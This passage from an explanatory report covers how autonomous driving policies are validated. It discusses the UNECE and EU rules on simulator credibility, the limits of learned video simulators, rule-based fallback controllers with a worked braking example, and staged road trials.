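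### What regulators ask of a simulator

Regulators have started to require evidence that simulators are credible. On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under the rules, manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, and UN News (2026) reports that their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria.

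The rules exist in two versions, each under a separate international agreement. Under the older agreement, from 1958, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to that agreement and voted on the other version. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* quotes a UNECE official who expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027, so as of December 2026 they are adopted but not in force.

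Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft rules, describes a "safety assurance" approach in place of explicit performance metrics. Manufacturers have to combine simulation with track and real-world tests. An amendment proposed in June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require them to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Detailed guidance on interpreting the rules, including those on simulation, was still a draft in the spring, with a revised version due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

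The European Union has similar requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out principles for judging the credibility of virtual tests of fully automated vehicles and requires manufacturers to report on vehicles in service. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), asked in January for comments on the UN draft and on how it might relate to future domestic action.

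Such requirements will probably be harder to meet with a learned model than with a hand-written simulator. A simulator's programmers can state that it leaves out icy roads, for example. Nobody chose what a video model leaves out, so its developers have to find the limits by testing, as in the crash tests of Vista. *Beyond the Benchmark* includes two useful checks of this kind. Replaying the recorded human path in the video model completed all 90 events without a failure, and the planner's four-second paths from real and generated images ended a median of 0.15 metres apart. But both checks concern ordinary human driving, so they are weak evidence of whether the model would show a crash correctly.

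### Fallback controllers and staged trials

Another safeguard is a fallback controller, which takes over when the policy fails or outputs a dangerous action. It is often a set of programmed rules, which can work better than a learned policy in emergencies. *LaWanle* cites a test on 28 kinds of safety-critical event in which a rule-based planner succeeded in 81 per cent of cases and the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62 per cent.

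A fallback controller can only help if it detects the danger in time. Suppose it takes over when the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres from a stationary vehicle. Even if it brakes immediately at 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop, so it hits the vehicle at about 9 m/s. Taking over earlier avoids this crash but causes more unnecessary braking, which can surprise the driver behind. If the fallback uses the same cameras and detector as the policy, it will miss any pedestrian the detector misses.

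Rules may also fail to address the policy's actual weakness. Gao, Gao and colleagues' policy includes a layer of rules that controls the car's speed. Removing the layer lowered the benchmark score in AlpaSim by 0.12 but made no clear difference to the number of turns the car completed, because the rules did not control steering.

Staged trials limit the harm from whatever these safeguards miss. A developer can first let the policy plan while a person drives, then test it on a closed track, then on public roads with a safety driver, and finally in a small area without a safety driver. The first stage is safe but open-loop, so it would not reveal the heading errors that made the models fail their turns. Track tests are closed-loop, but they cover only the situations that someone thought to stage. By the 3/N rule, sixty successful tests of another car cutting in show only that the policy fails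 less than about 5 per cent of the time, and only for cars that cut in the way the test car did.

Most of the evidence about rare crashes can therefore be collected only after the public is exposed to the policy. This is one reason the new UN rules require monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service. A thousand cars that each drive 50 km a day cover 2.4 million km in 48 days, but if the manufacturer retrains the policy during that time, the earlier kilometres are evidence about the previous version.
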